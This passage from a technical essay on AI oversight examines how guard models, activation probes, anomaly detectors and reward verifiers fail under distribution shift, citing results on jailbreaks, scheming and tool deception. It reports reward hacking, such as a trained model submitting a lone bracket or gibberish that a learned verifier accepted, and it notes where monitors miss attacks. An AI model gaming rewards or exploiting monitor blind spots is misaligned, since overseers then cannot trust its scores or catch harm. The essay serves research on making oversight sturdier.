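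Feng and colleagues combined the monitors by adding a weighted anomaly score to the guard model's score. They chose the largest weight that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, then reset the threshold to keep the false positive rate on familiar traffic at 1%. The table gives recall for the Gemma 2 9B guard model.

| | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
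|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling answers | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
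| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven unseen failures | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report that average recall rose from 39% to 45%, but that average includes the familiar conversations. On the seven unseen failures alone, recall rose from 31% to 39%. That gain is slightly larger, but recall was lower both before and after.

Jailbreaks and scheming account for most of the improvement, while insecure code and both kinds of tool deception still go almost undetected. Perplexity does badly on tool deception because only a few tokens in the conversation are unusual, and averaging dilutes them. The Mahalanobis detector depends on what information the guard model's activations preserve. Feng and colleagues found that in a larger guard model, familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe. Adding the detector helped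 most with failures far from this line and less with sycophancy, which lay close to it.

The source of the activations also mattered. When Feng and colleagues took the activations from the original pretrained model instead of the guard model, the Mahalanobis detector raised the published average by less than a point. They seem to have chosen the better version after comparing recall on the same test sets, so the 44.8% may be slightly inflated.

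Neither detector is an untuned rule, because both depend on the same safe training conversations as the guard model, and the Mahalanobis detector must also estimate a covariance for every pair of activations. Their benefit seems to come from testing whether a conversation is unfamiliar, which the guard model does not do, and to have little to do with simplicity.

### Larger models, lower thresholds and false alarms

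Adding the detectors can help as much as using a far larger guard model. With both detectors, a guard model built on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had a published average of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for the 32-billion-parameter version without them. For the Gemma models, size helped more. Going from 2 to 27 billion parameters raised the average from 29.5% to 40.4%, while adding both detectors to the 2-billion-parameter model raised it only to 34.8%.

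An operator could also lower the guard model's threshold. When Feng and colleagues let the Gemma 2 9B guard model flag 2% of familiar safe conversations instead of 1%, its average recall rose from 38.8% to 44.1%, most of the way to what both detectors achieved. This requires no new software, but it doubles the false alarms on ordinary traffic.

The detectors keep false alarms at 1% only while harmless traffic looks familiar. On the 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili, the guard model alone raised no false alarms. With perplexity added it flagged 10.9% of them, with Mahalanobis distance 98.4%, and with both 97.8%. (The benchmark has no unsafe conversations in Swahili, so it does not show whether the guard model copes with the language or simply flags nothing written in it.)

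A regime shift often brings a lot of harmless new traffic, so the detector may do worst when an operator wants to rely on it. If a tenth of the 100,000 daily transcripts in the running example arrived in a new language, a false positive rate of 98.4% on them would produce about 9,800 false alarms a day. Before the shift, the guard model flagged 1,079 transcripts in total.

Feng and colleagues reduced the Mahalanobis detector's false positive rate on Swahili to 7.6%, with no loss of average recall, by adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to its data. Before making this kind of repair, someone has to confirm that the new conversations are harmless, which is easier for a translation than for an unfamiliar kind of agent behaviour.

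### Activation probes on new data

Researchers often report a probe's performance as its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (counting ties as half), so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. If two harmful cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful case scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

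AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if a shift lowers every score by the same amount. A monitor with a fixed threshold would then miss more harmful cases. A good AUROC on new data therefore shows that the scores still help distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones, but the old threshold may no longer work.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) found that probes performed well on new data. The probes detect high-stakes interactions, meaning ones that could have serious consequences, such as a request for medical advice. The researchers trained them entirely on examples written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. The mean AUROC was above 0.91. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught only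 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best monitor based on a full language model. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the same model decided what counted as high-stakes in both training and testing.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, got much worse results. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, and it was more than 98% accurate on held-back examples from those datasets. Across seven models and two training sets, the probes caught between 0% and 43% of the requests in HarmBench and AdvBench, two other collections of harmful requests. They also wrongly flagged 5% to 21% of a new set of harmless requests.

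Wang and colleagues found that the probes had learned typical phrasing and trigger words. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in the requests while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly passed only 8% to 37% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o reworded the same requests to remove the instruction-like phrasing, the probes passed 83% to 100% of those tested. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process.

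The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, while AUROC does not depend on a threshold. They also used only the activations at the last word-piece. McKenzie and colleagues found that this design consistently performed poorly, and their best probes combined activations from all the word-pieces. Their training data also covered many situations and writing styles, and they removed examples that a word-count classifier could identify from a few words. A probe trained on two datasets can separate them by style without learning much about harm.

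Even the better probes had this problem. McKenzie and colleagues' probe marked a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not when they deleted the word "emergency".

A small probe is still fitted to data, so its simplicity does not protect it from a shift. If an operator falls back from a guard model to a probe trained on the same conversations, both may have learned the same misleading cues. The probe is worth having because it takes less compute to run and is easier to retrain, but these advantages do not make it more robust.

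### When inputs become long

Kramár and colleagues' probes for Gemini show how much can depend on one design choice. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and chose every threshold without using long ones. They then tested the probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, with a harmful request placed among pages of code.

| Probe | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
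|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over the prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, highest short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but in a very long prompt the harmless text still outweighs a short attack. Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests a fix that computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average as the score. A harmful paragraph then counts as much in a long prompt as in a short one. Training on long prompts worked about as well but made training 22 times as expensive.

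The two linear probes in the table use the same training method. The second differs only in how it combines its scores, taking the maximum of a moving average with a preset constant. This change nearly eliminated missed long attacks without any long training data, but the probe flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about computer security. Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts because they offer more chances for a false high score. One of the more elaborate designs flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

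Kramár and colleagues could design the repair because they knew which shift to expect, but the repair didn't protect against other shifts. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as innocent-looking stories, the repaired probe missed 42% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier, missed 21%.

### When the monitored model changes

Model updates degraded Duan's probes much more for some behaviours than for others. Duan trained probes for four behaviours on two small open-weight models, then tested them without retraining after twelve kinds of model update. On average across the updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests of probes for personal information, 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high-stakes situations, and 8% for whether the model would refuse a request. Fine-tuning caused a drop this large in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method, while quantization did so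 in at most 3%.

Duan suggests that the probe for personal information is fragile because it has to detect a narrow detail of the text. Some of the fine-tuning also taught the models to remove personal information, which probably changed the activations the probe was reading. But fine-tuning a model on safety data left the refusal probe fairly stable, so retraining a behaviour does not always break its monitor.

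Recall at the threshold an operator would use can drop substantially even when AUROC falls only slightly. For the high-stakes probe, the median fall in AUROC was 0.014, but median recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 12 percentage points. The recall figure is rough because the test set had at most about 150 harmless examples, so a 1% false positive rate amounts to one or two false positives.

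In a smaller set of tests, Duan could repair every stale probe without new labels by running the same texts through the old and new models and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones. Operators also know when each model update happens. An update is therefore a weak reason to keep an untuned rule permanently, although such a rule could cover the hours before the probes have been checked.

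### Comparisons with less fitted monitors

None of these studies compared a guard model or probe with a fully untuned rule, such as a fixed list of forbidden actions, on the same shifted data, though some came close.

Wang and colleagues compared their probes with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that here used counts of words and short phrases. Its accuracy on familiar data was between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. This supports their argument that surface patterns are enough to separate the familiar datasets. But naive Bayes, like the probes, was fitted to those datasets, so the result gives no reason to expect word counts to work better than the probes after a shift.

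Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, varied how closely a probe was fitted. One version averaged the activations of safe and unsafe training prompts separately at each layer and scored a new prompt by which average its activations were closer to. Another fitted an optimised boundary between the two groups. Sim and Park tested both on nine language models and seven safety benchmarks. They also used a form of leave-one-dataset-out testing, in which they trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh. They had marked three benchmarks as hard before comparing methods. The table gives AUROC.

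| | Class averages | Optimised boundary | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar benchmarks | 0.883 | 0.950 | 0.951 |
| Unseen benchmark, all seven | 0.874 | 0.882 | 0.890 |
| Unseen benchmark, three hard ones | 0.837 | 0.825 | 0.829 |

On the hard unseen benchmarks, the less closely fitted probe caught 37.5% of unsafe prompts at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 33.8% for the optimised boundary. This gain was much smaller than the probe's loss on familiar data. Combining the two lost nothing on familiar data and kept about a third of the gain in AUROC on the hard benchmarks. These results favour adding the simpler method to the fitted one rather than replacing it, at least when nobody knows whether a shift has happened.

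Another alternative is to prompt a general-purpose language model to judge each conversation. The model isn't trained on the monitor's labelled examples, though its developers have trained it on a great deal of other data. McKenzie and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter model used this way beat their probes on new data, but the probes overtook it after additional training on labelled examples from the new datasets.

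A smaller prompted model did much worse in the tests by Feng and colleagues. They took a version of Gemma 2 9B trained only to follow instructions, gave it a set of written principles, and asked it to score each conversation. Its published average was 18.2%, less than half that of the guard model, but it caught 14.7% of hidden tool calls, compared with the guard model's 2.8%. With the five other base models, the same method caught nothing at a 1% false positive rate. The prompted models gave some ordinary safe conversations very bad scores, so staying within that rate required an extremely strict threshold.

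The prompted 70-billion-parameter model is not simple, yet it did better on new data than the small probes. A fallback seems to need independence from the data that misled the main monitor. A simple untuned rule has that independence, but a large, complicated system can have it too.

### Asking for help at random

Research on agents that play games or control robots has directly tested monitors and anomaly detectors against a rule that uses no information about the situation. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right, and it ran past the coin when the coin later appeared elsewhere.

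Trinh and colleagues tested ways for an agent to decide when to hand control to an expert for a single step. Five methods asked for help when the agent's choice of action looked uncertain. Two others used Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that trains a neural network to map familiar inputs close to a central point and treats distant inputs as anomalous. One applied it to the screen image and the other to the agent's internal representation of that image. A random rule asked for help with a fixed probability at each step. They compared the methods over 1,000 game levels, at equal rates of asking for help.

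All the methods improved on an agent that never asked, but asking at random clearly beat the five uncertainty methods and roughly matched the anomaly detectors. The uncertainty methods mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after the agent had already missed the coin. The agent had been confident while running past because the coin's position had never mattered in training. Further tests suggested that the agent's internal representation did not include the coin, so no detector using that representation could flag that the coin had moved.

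Methods trained in the changed game did far better than asking at random. One of them learned to ask only when the coin was visible. Knowing the new conditions therefore helped a lot, but an agent would not normally know them in advance.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench, also subtracts a penalty for each step the expert controls. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking the expert at random was among the strongest. Random asking had one fitted parameter, the rate of asking, which the researchers tuned in a simulated test with a deliberately weakened agent. Simple scores based on the agent's confidence significantly outperformed the anomaly detector Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments.

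The success of random asking does not carry over to screening transcripts for rare harm. An agent makes many decisions in each game, and Trinh and colleagues suspect that random asking worked because it brought in the expert early, before a mistake. A harmful transcript is one item among thousands. In the running example, reviewing 1,034 random transcripts a day would find about one harmful one, while the guard model finds 35 with the same number of reviews, even after the shift. Random review is useful for estimating what the guard model misses, but it would be a very poor replacement for the model.

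### Simple and deep anomaly detectors for time series

Operators may also want to detect anomalies in a series of measurements, such as server load or the daily number of flagged transcripts. Researchers have argued for years about whether deep neural networks do this better than simple statistics. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) found serious flaws in most of the series in several popular test collections, and concluded that much of the apparent progress might not be real.

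TSB-AD, a benchmark released in 2024, was a response to such problems. According to *No Scale Left Behind* (2026), it contains 1,070 curated series from 40 datasets and separates the series used for tuning detectors from those used for the final comparison. It also omits point adjustment, a scoring step that *PaAno+* (2026) identifies as a source of bias. Point adjustment credits a detector with an entire anomalous stretch if it flags just one moment of it, which can make even poor detectors look good.

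Simple methods have remained competitive under better tests. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) tested an ordinary linear regression that predicts each value from past ones and treats large errors as anomalies. It consistently beat recent deep detectors across a wide range of benchmarks and needed orders of magnitude less computation. Not every comparison favours simple methods. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) found that variational autoencoders, neural networks that learn to compress and reconstruct normal data, did well on anomalies in the shape of a series. In the same study, general-purpose pretrained models struggled to beat specialised detectors. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026) cites several surveys that found no detector best for every kind of data.

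The regression's coefficients are fitted to past data, so its success shows a simple fitted method beating complicated fitted ones. Detectors also score well on these benchmarks by finding labelled anomalies, but after a regime shift the operator needs a detector that still works when what counts as normal has changed. A detector fitted to the old regime may keep flagging ordinary days in the new one, much as the Mahalanobis detector flagged harmless Swahili.

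## Reward models: learned scores against exact checks

Developers use a reward model's scores to update the model whose outputs it scores. Each update makes high-scoring outputs more likely, including those that scored high by mistake. Training therefore pushes the model towards outputs that were absent from the reward model's training data, especially those it scores too highly, so the oversight process itself causes the shift. A monitor's verdicts do not normally change the model it watches, so the shifts it faces usually have other causes, such as users sending longer prompts.

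This kind of shift is easy to miss because it looks like progress. When a reward model fails, its scores keep reaching new highs, whereas a failing guard model flags slightly fewer transcripts. But developers can stop the shift at any time by pausing the training run. Pausing wastes time and computing power but doesn't leave conversations unscreened, as pausing a guard model would.

### How training finds a reward model's errors

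Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns high scores by exploiting errors in the reward. In early work on summarising online posts, heavy optimisation against a reward model produced a summary of a 28-year-old's question about taking up gymnastics that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) measured the effect by using a large reward model in place of human judgement and training smaller ones on its labels. With more optimisation against a small model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

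*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes reward hacking partly to the evaluator and the trained model adapting to each other. It covers training on human preferences, on AI feedback, and on answers that a program can verify, so exact checks can be gamed too. For example, a program can pass its tests by recognising the test inputs.

The arithmetic of a common training method shows how a rare error can spread. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its technical report on a reasoning model. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and each answer gets a reward r. The algorithm then computes the answer's advantage,

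(r − mean) / standard deviation,

using the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and the others less likely.

Suppose all 16 answers in a group are wrong, but the reward model mistakenly gives one a reward of 1 and the rest 0. That answer's advantage is about 3.9, compared with −0.26 for each of the others, so the update strongly reinforces it. If the reward model accepts 2% of wrong answers and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one answer in 28% of groups of 16 wrong answers. These updates mostly cancel out unless the accepted answers share a feature that the model being trained can reproduce, such as an opening phrase, in which case the feature spreads.

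This example of what the developer would see is invented and separate from the guard model. A model answers 40% of questions correctly. A learned verifier, a reward model that judges whether an answer is right, accepts 95% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. The average reward is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.392. Training then changes half of the wrong answers into a form the verifier accepts, and for simplicity the verifier rejects the other half. The table also includes an exact check that accepts 86% of right answers and no wrong ones.

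| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 40% | 40% |
| Wrong answers the learned verifier accepts | 2% | 50% |
| Average reward from the learned verifier | 0.392 | 0.68 |
| Average reward from the exact check | 0.344 | 0.344 |

A developer who still trusted the verifier's old error rates would conclude that accuracy had risen to about 71%. The exact check understates accuracy both times, but it does not show a false improvement.

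### Changes in wording and subject

Training changes how a model words its answers, and developers often use a reward model on subjects missing from its training data. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested two types of reward model under both kinds of change. An explicit reward model adds a layer to a language model that converts its internal representation of the prompt and answer into a score. An implicit one has no extra layer and scores answer y to prompt x as

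β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where π is the probability that the trained model assigns to the answer, π₀ is the probability that the model assigned before this training, and β is a constant. An answer therefore scores high if training has made the model more likely to write it.

Both types learn from pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. Accuracy is the share of new pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher, so guessing gives 50%. For the models trained on general chat, the change in wording was to paraphrases and translations of the test answers, and the change in subject was to maths and code. For those trained on maths, the change in wording was to a different maths test, and the change in subject was to chat and code. The table gives averages over six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

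| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Familiar data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | New subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Familiar data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | New subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models generalised better than the implicit ones to new wording, but not to new subjects. After training on chat, the implicit models did better on maths and code than on familiar data. The shift itself probably didn't help them, since the test sets differ and some may contain easier pairs. After training on maths, both types were right 97% of the time on familiar problems but close to chance on new subjects.

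A smaller experiment suggests why wording affects implicit models so much. Razin and colleagues trained both types of model to prefer agreement with a statement to disagreement, using four phrasings of each. On paraphrases, the explicit models were always right, while the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. Training that makes certain words more likely can make others less likely, even when they mean the same thing.

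These results don't help developers much in choosing a more robust reward model in advance, because the better type depends on the shift. But developers can sometimes repair a known weakness. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, note that reward models often reward length or formatting as if it were quality. They retrained theirs on answers that a language model had made better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy. They also paired answers with unrelated questions and labelled the pairs as ties. Average accuracy on a standard benchmark rose by up to 5.4%.

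Fitting a reward model closely to its task can also make it more robust. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested models that use a recording of a robot to score its progress on an instruction from 1 to 5. They reworded the instructions without changing the recordings. The table shows how often a model gave the same recording a failing score (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) under another.

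| | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Action restated as goal, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 4B (dedicated) | 3.4% | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| RoboReward 8B (dedicated) | 3.4% | 10.2% | 11.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | 20.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3% | 56.3% | 60.7% |

The two dedicated reward models were more self-consistent than all 14 general-purpose models, many of which were much larger. Within two families of general models, the larger versions tended to be less stable. This is evidence against a simple rule that fitted systems are more fragile than general ones.

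The comparison may somewhat favour the dedicated models. The researchers who trained them also compiled the recordings on which the benchmark is based, so its tasks and scoring may resemble the models' training data. The dedicated models' stability also mattered less in one practical test, where each model had to pick the best of 20 recordings. Claude Sonnet 4.6's picks fell short of the best recording by 0.58 points on average, and RoboReward 8B's by 0.60.

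### What exact checks reject

For some tasks, developers can replace the learned score with an exact answer check. For maths, they use rule-based verifiers, which apply handwritten rules to decide whether two answers match. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular ones on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. GPT-4o supplied the ground-truth labels, which agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000.

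False positives were very rare. About 99% or more of the maths answers each program accepted were right. False negatives were much more common. The table shows the share of right answers each program accepted.

| | Easiest maths set | Hardest maths set | Average of four maths sets | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl (mainly compares text) | 92% | 78% | 86% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math (interprets formulas) | 95% | 86% | 92% | 58% |
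| Hugging Face (interprets formulas) | 95% | 88% | 93% | 47% |

Huang and colleagues report an average of 86%, but this matches only the crudest of the three programs. The other two reject 7% or 8% of right answers in maths. In one case, the model answered 45° and the known solution was π/4, which is the same angle. The model cannot learn the accepted form for each question, because it depends on who wrote the solution.

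The exact checks also rejected more correct answers from strong reasoning models than from weaker ones, partly because only the strong models solved the problems with complicated answers. An untuned rule can therefore lose recall as a model improves during training, even though the rule hasn't changed.

A false negative wastes training but, unlike a false positive, doesn't reward a wrong answer. If the check rejects all 16 answers to a question, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. If it rejects some right answers and accepts others, the model learns to avoid the rejected form.

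### Learned verifiers during training

Huang and colleagues then tried to recover the rejected answers with a hybrid verifier. A rule-based program checks each answer first, and a learned verifier rechecks only those the program rejects. With this second check, the share of correct answers accepted rose by about three percentage points, while precision stayed above 98%.

They used several versions to train a 7-billion-parameter model. One included a small reasoning model that had not been specially trained as a verifier, and another included the same model after fine-tuning on about 20,000 judgements. They also tried General-Verifier, a fine-tuned verifier from another team. The first two columns of results give average scores on six maths benchmarks, and the last gives scores on graduate-level science questions.

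| Reward during training | DeepScaleR (maths) | Skywork-OR1 (maths) | WebInstruct (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Exact check alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Exact check and General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Exact check and their fine-tuned verifier | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The untuned reasoning model did best on DeepScaleR, with 57.3. Fine-tuning raised its recall on a fixed set of answers from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. During training, however, the reward from the fine-tuned version surged after about 450 updates, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell steeply. The model being trained had learned to submit a single character, such as an opening curly bracket, or a long run of gibberish. On the science data, the same verifier left the model slightly worse than before training.

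The exact check was still running in these experiments and rejected the brackets and the gibberish, but the hybrid passed every rejected answer to the learned verifier, which accepted them. Adding a second verifier makes oversight more permissive if either one can accept an answer, unlike adding a second monitor that can flag transcripts on its own, which makes oversight more cautious.

Accuracy on a fixed test therefore did not predict which verifier a model would exploit during training. Huang and colleagues also attacked the verifiers directly with 13 kinds of junk answer, such as empty symbols or a prefix claiming that the answer was correct. Empty symbols fooled the fine-tuned verifier 30% of the time and its untuned version 24% of the time, although only the fine-tuned verifier had been exploited in training. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model being trained was too weak to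 find the untuned verifier's flaws. If so, a stronger model may exploit a verifier that a weaker one did not.

Some learned verifiers resisted the attacks. xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, accepted at most about 1% of the junk answers in each of the main categories. When Huang and colleagues trained a model with it, its reward stayed within 0.004 of one based on GPT-4o's judgement. They think verifiers that write out their reasoning are easier to mislead because a junk answer can steer that reasoning. This was a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, but it shows that one learned verifier can stay reliable during training in which another fails.

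### DeepSeek's use of rules

DeepSeek used exact checks of maths answers and code to train R1-Zero, the first version of its reasoning model. Another rule rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer between the right markers. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the company avoided learned reward models on these tasks because it had found them susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

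The rules worked very well where they applied. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that R1-Zero's score on a 2024 maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was weak at writing and open-ended questions, which the rules did not cover.

For R1 itself, DeepSeek therefore brought back learned reward models for helpfulness and safety but kept the rules for maths, code and logic. It used the learned scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because longer use risked reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming problems fell.

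This limited use of learned rewards seems to have helped. During the final stage, R1's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, while its maths competition score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. However, a language model grades the AlpacaEval responses and could share some of the reward model's biases. The stage also included other training, which may account for some of the improvement.

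DeepSeek decided in advance which rewards would come from rules and which from learned scores. Its experience supports limiting how long a model trains against a learned reward, but it does not show how well switching to rules would work after something had gone wrong.

### Falling back during a training run

A fallback during training begins with pausing updates, since every further update strengthens the exploit. To know when to pause, developers need a second score that is not used in training. Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and compared the verifier's reward with GPT-4o's judgement. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study training in which a verifier grades answers against a written list of criteria. They use a panel of three judges from different model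 families, so that a flaw in one has less influence. They also look for cases where the criteria themselves omit something, which a better verifier would not fix.

The next step is to return to a checkpoint from before the two scores diverged, because pausing alone would leave the model with the behavior it has learned. Going back may not recover all the lost performance. The best checkpoint from the exploited Skywork-OR1 run still scored 3.2 points below the best one from the run with exact checks alone. The verifier may have been steering training badly before the gap became obvious, or the exploited run may have had fewer useful updates.

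If training resumed from the old checkpoint with the same reward, the model would probably find the same exploit again. So the developers should score only the answers that a program can check exactly, and stop using the learned verifier to recheck rejected answers, since that recheck accepted the brackets.

The remaining tasks go to people, who cannot work as fast as the reward model they replace. DeepSeek's method produces 512 answers per update, or about 205,000 over 400 updates. If half of those were open-ended and each took a minute to grade, people would need about 1,700 hours. Having them write or correct a smaller set of examples for ordinary supervised training is more practical. DeepSeek did this for tasks without a reliable reward, and limited reinforcement learning on them to a few hundred updates.

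The fallback also narrows what the model learns. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that exact checks generally need a known answer, and that many judge only the final result, so they cannot identify which step went wrong. Learned reward models can score new questions and individual steps, although their accuracy can fall when the subject, difficulty or format changes. Even where an exact check applies, it may reject many valid answers. On the general science questions, the programs that Huang and colleagues tested rejected between 42% and 65% of right answers. Training with one of these programs still raised the model's score by five points, while training with the exploited verifier lowered it.

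## Choosing the rule to fall back on

Exact answer checks are the obvious fallback for a reward model that grades maths, but they need a known answer. Conversations have no such answer, so the operator of a guard model has to choose among cruder rules. The operator should choose before a shift, because afterwards nobody will have the labels needed to compare the rules.

### What to look for

A good fallback contains few numbers or choices that came from the old regime, because a shift can make them wrong. They aren't always obvious. A list of 500 keywords has no weights, but if someone compiled it from last year's attacks, every word on it was chosen to fit those attacks. When users switch from English to Swahili, an English list flags nothing, and the operator sees no sign of a problem.

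A blocklist raises no flag when an AI agent does something nobody foresaw. An allowlist names the actions the agent may take and sends everything else to a reviewer. If a new feature brings new kinds of action, the allowlist produces a flood of flags, which is a nuisance, but people notice it. Similarly, if a rule depends on a log field that is blank, the transcript should go to a reviewer.

But reviewers have to read the transcripts that the rule flags. In the running example, the simple rule flags 3,052 transcripts a day (55 harmful and 2,997 harmless), about three times as many as the guard model flags after the shift. If reviewers can read only 2,000 a day and pick them at random from those flagged, they will find about 36 harmful ones. With the stale guard model, they would have found 35 for about half the work, so a backlog can remove nearly all of the rule's advantage.

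If the operator plans to add the rule to the guard model, it also matters whether the two make the same mistakes. After the shift, the guard model misses 65 of the 100 harmful transcripts. If the rule's misses are independent of the guard model's, adding it cuts the number missed to about 29. If the rule catches everything the guard model catches and 20 more, the two together still miss 45, and the operator might as well use the rule alone. Feng and colleagues' ensemble of guard models didn't help because the models' mistakes overlapped in this way.

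A rule that worked after one shift may have been lucky, so a record across several regimes is much stronger evidence, but few rules have one. The rule that a customer who hasn't bought anything for some months won't return has at least been tested widely. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite a study of 60 datasets, covering events from purchases to hospital admissions and terrorist attacks, in which this kind of rule predicted repeats more accurately than two standard statistical methods. The datasets cover different settings rather than successive regimes in one setting, but the rule's success across them makes luck a less likely explanation.

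Simple rules are also easy to work out, so the operator should assume that attackers know them. Knowing a rule helps an attacker less if the rule limits the harm itself than if it detects signs of harm. If an agent may send only twenty emails an hour, a spammer who knows the limit can still send at most 480 a day from that agent. But an attacker who knows that a monitor flags the word "malware" can avoid the word without making the attack less harmful.

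### Adding up warning signs

An operator who has several weak warning signs but no new labels could add the signs up with equal weights. Equal-weight portfolios do well because fitted weights contain so much estimation error, and psychologists had found a similar result decades earlier when predicting grades and diagnoses. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, calls a weighted sum "proper" if the analyst chose the weights to predict the outcome as well as possible, and "improper" if the weights came from anywhere else, such as intuition or a decision to make them all equal.

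The table gives correlations between predictions and outcomes for three groups of people. The random weights had the right sign but a random size.

| | Expert judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis (861 patients, 11 test scores) | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades (90 students, 10 cues) | 0.33 and 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
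| Later faculty ratings (111 students, 3 cues) | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat fitted ones in two of Dawes's three datasets. The count can look like three of four because Dawes lists the 90 students twice, once for each group of judges who assessed them. Equal weights did clearly worse on the psychiatric patients, where there were 78 patients for every test score. According to Dawes, fitted weights may need 15 or 20 observations per cue before they do better than equal weights on new cases, and the grades study had nine per cue.

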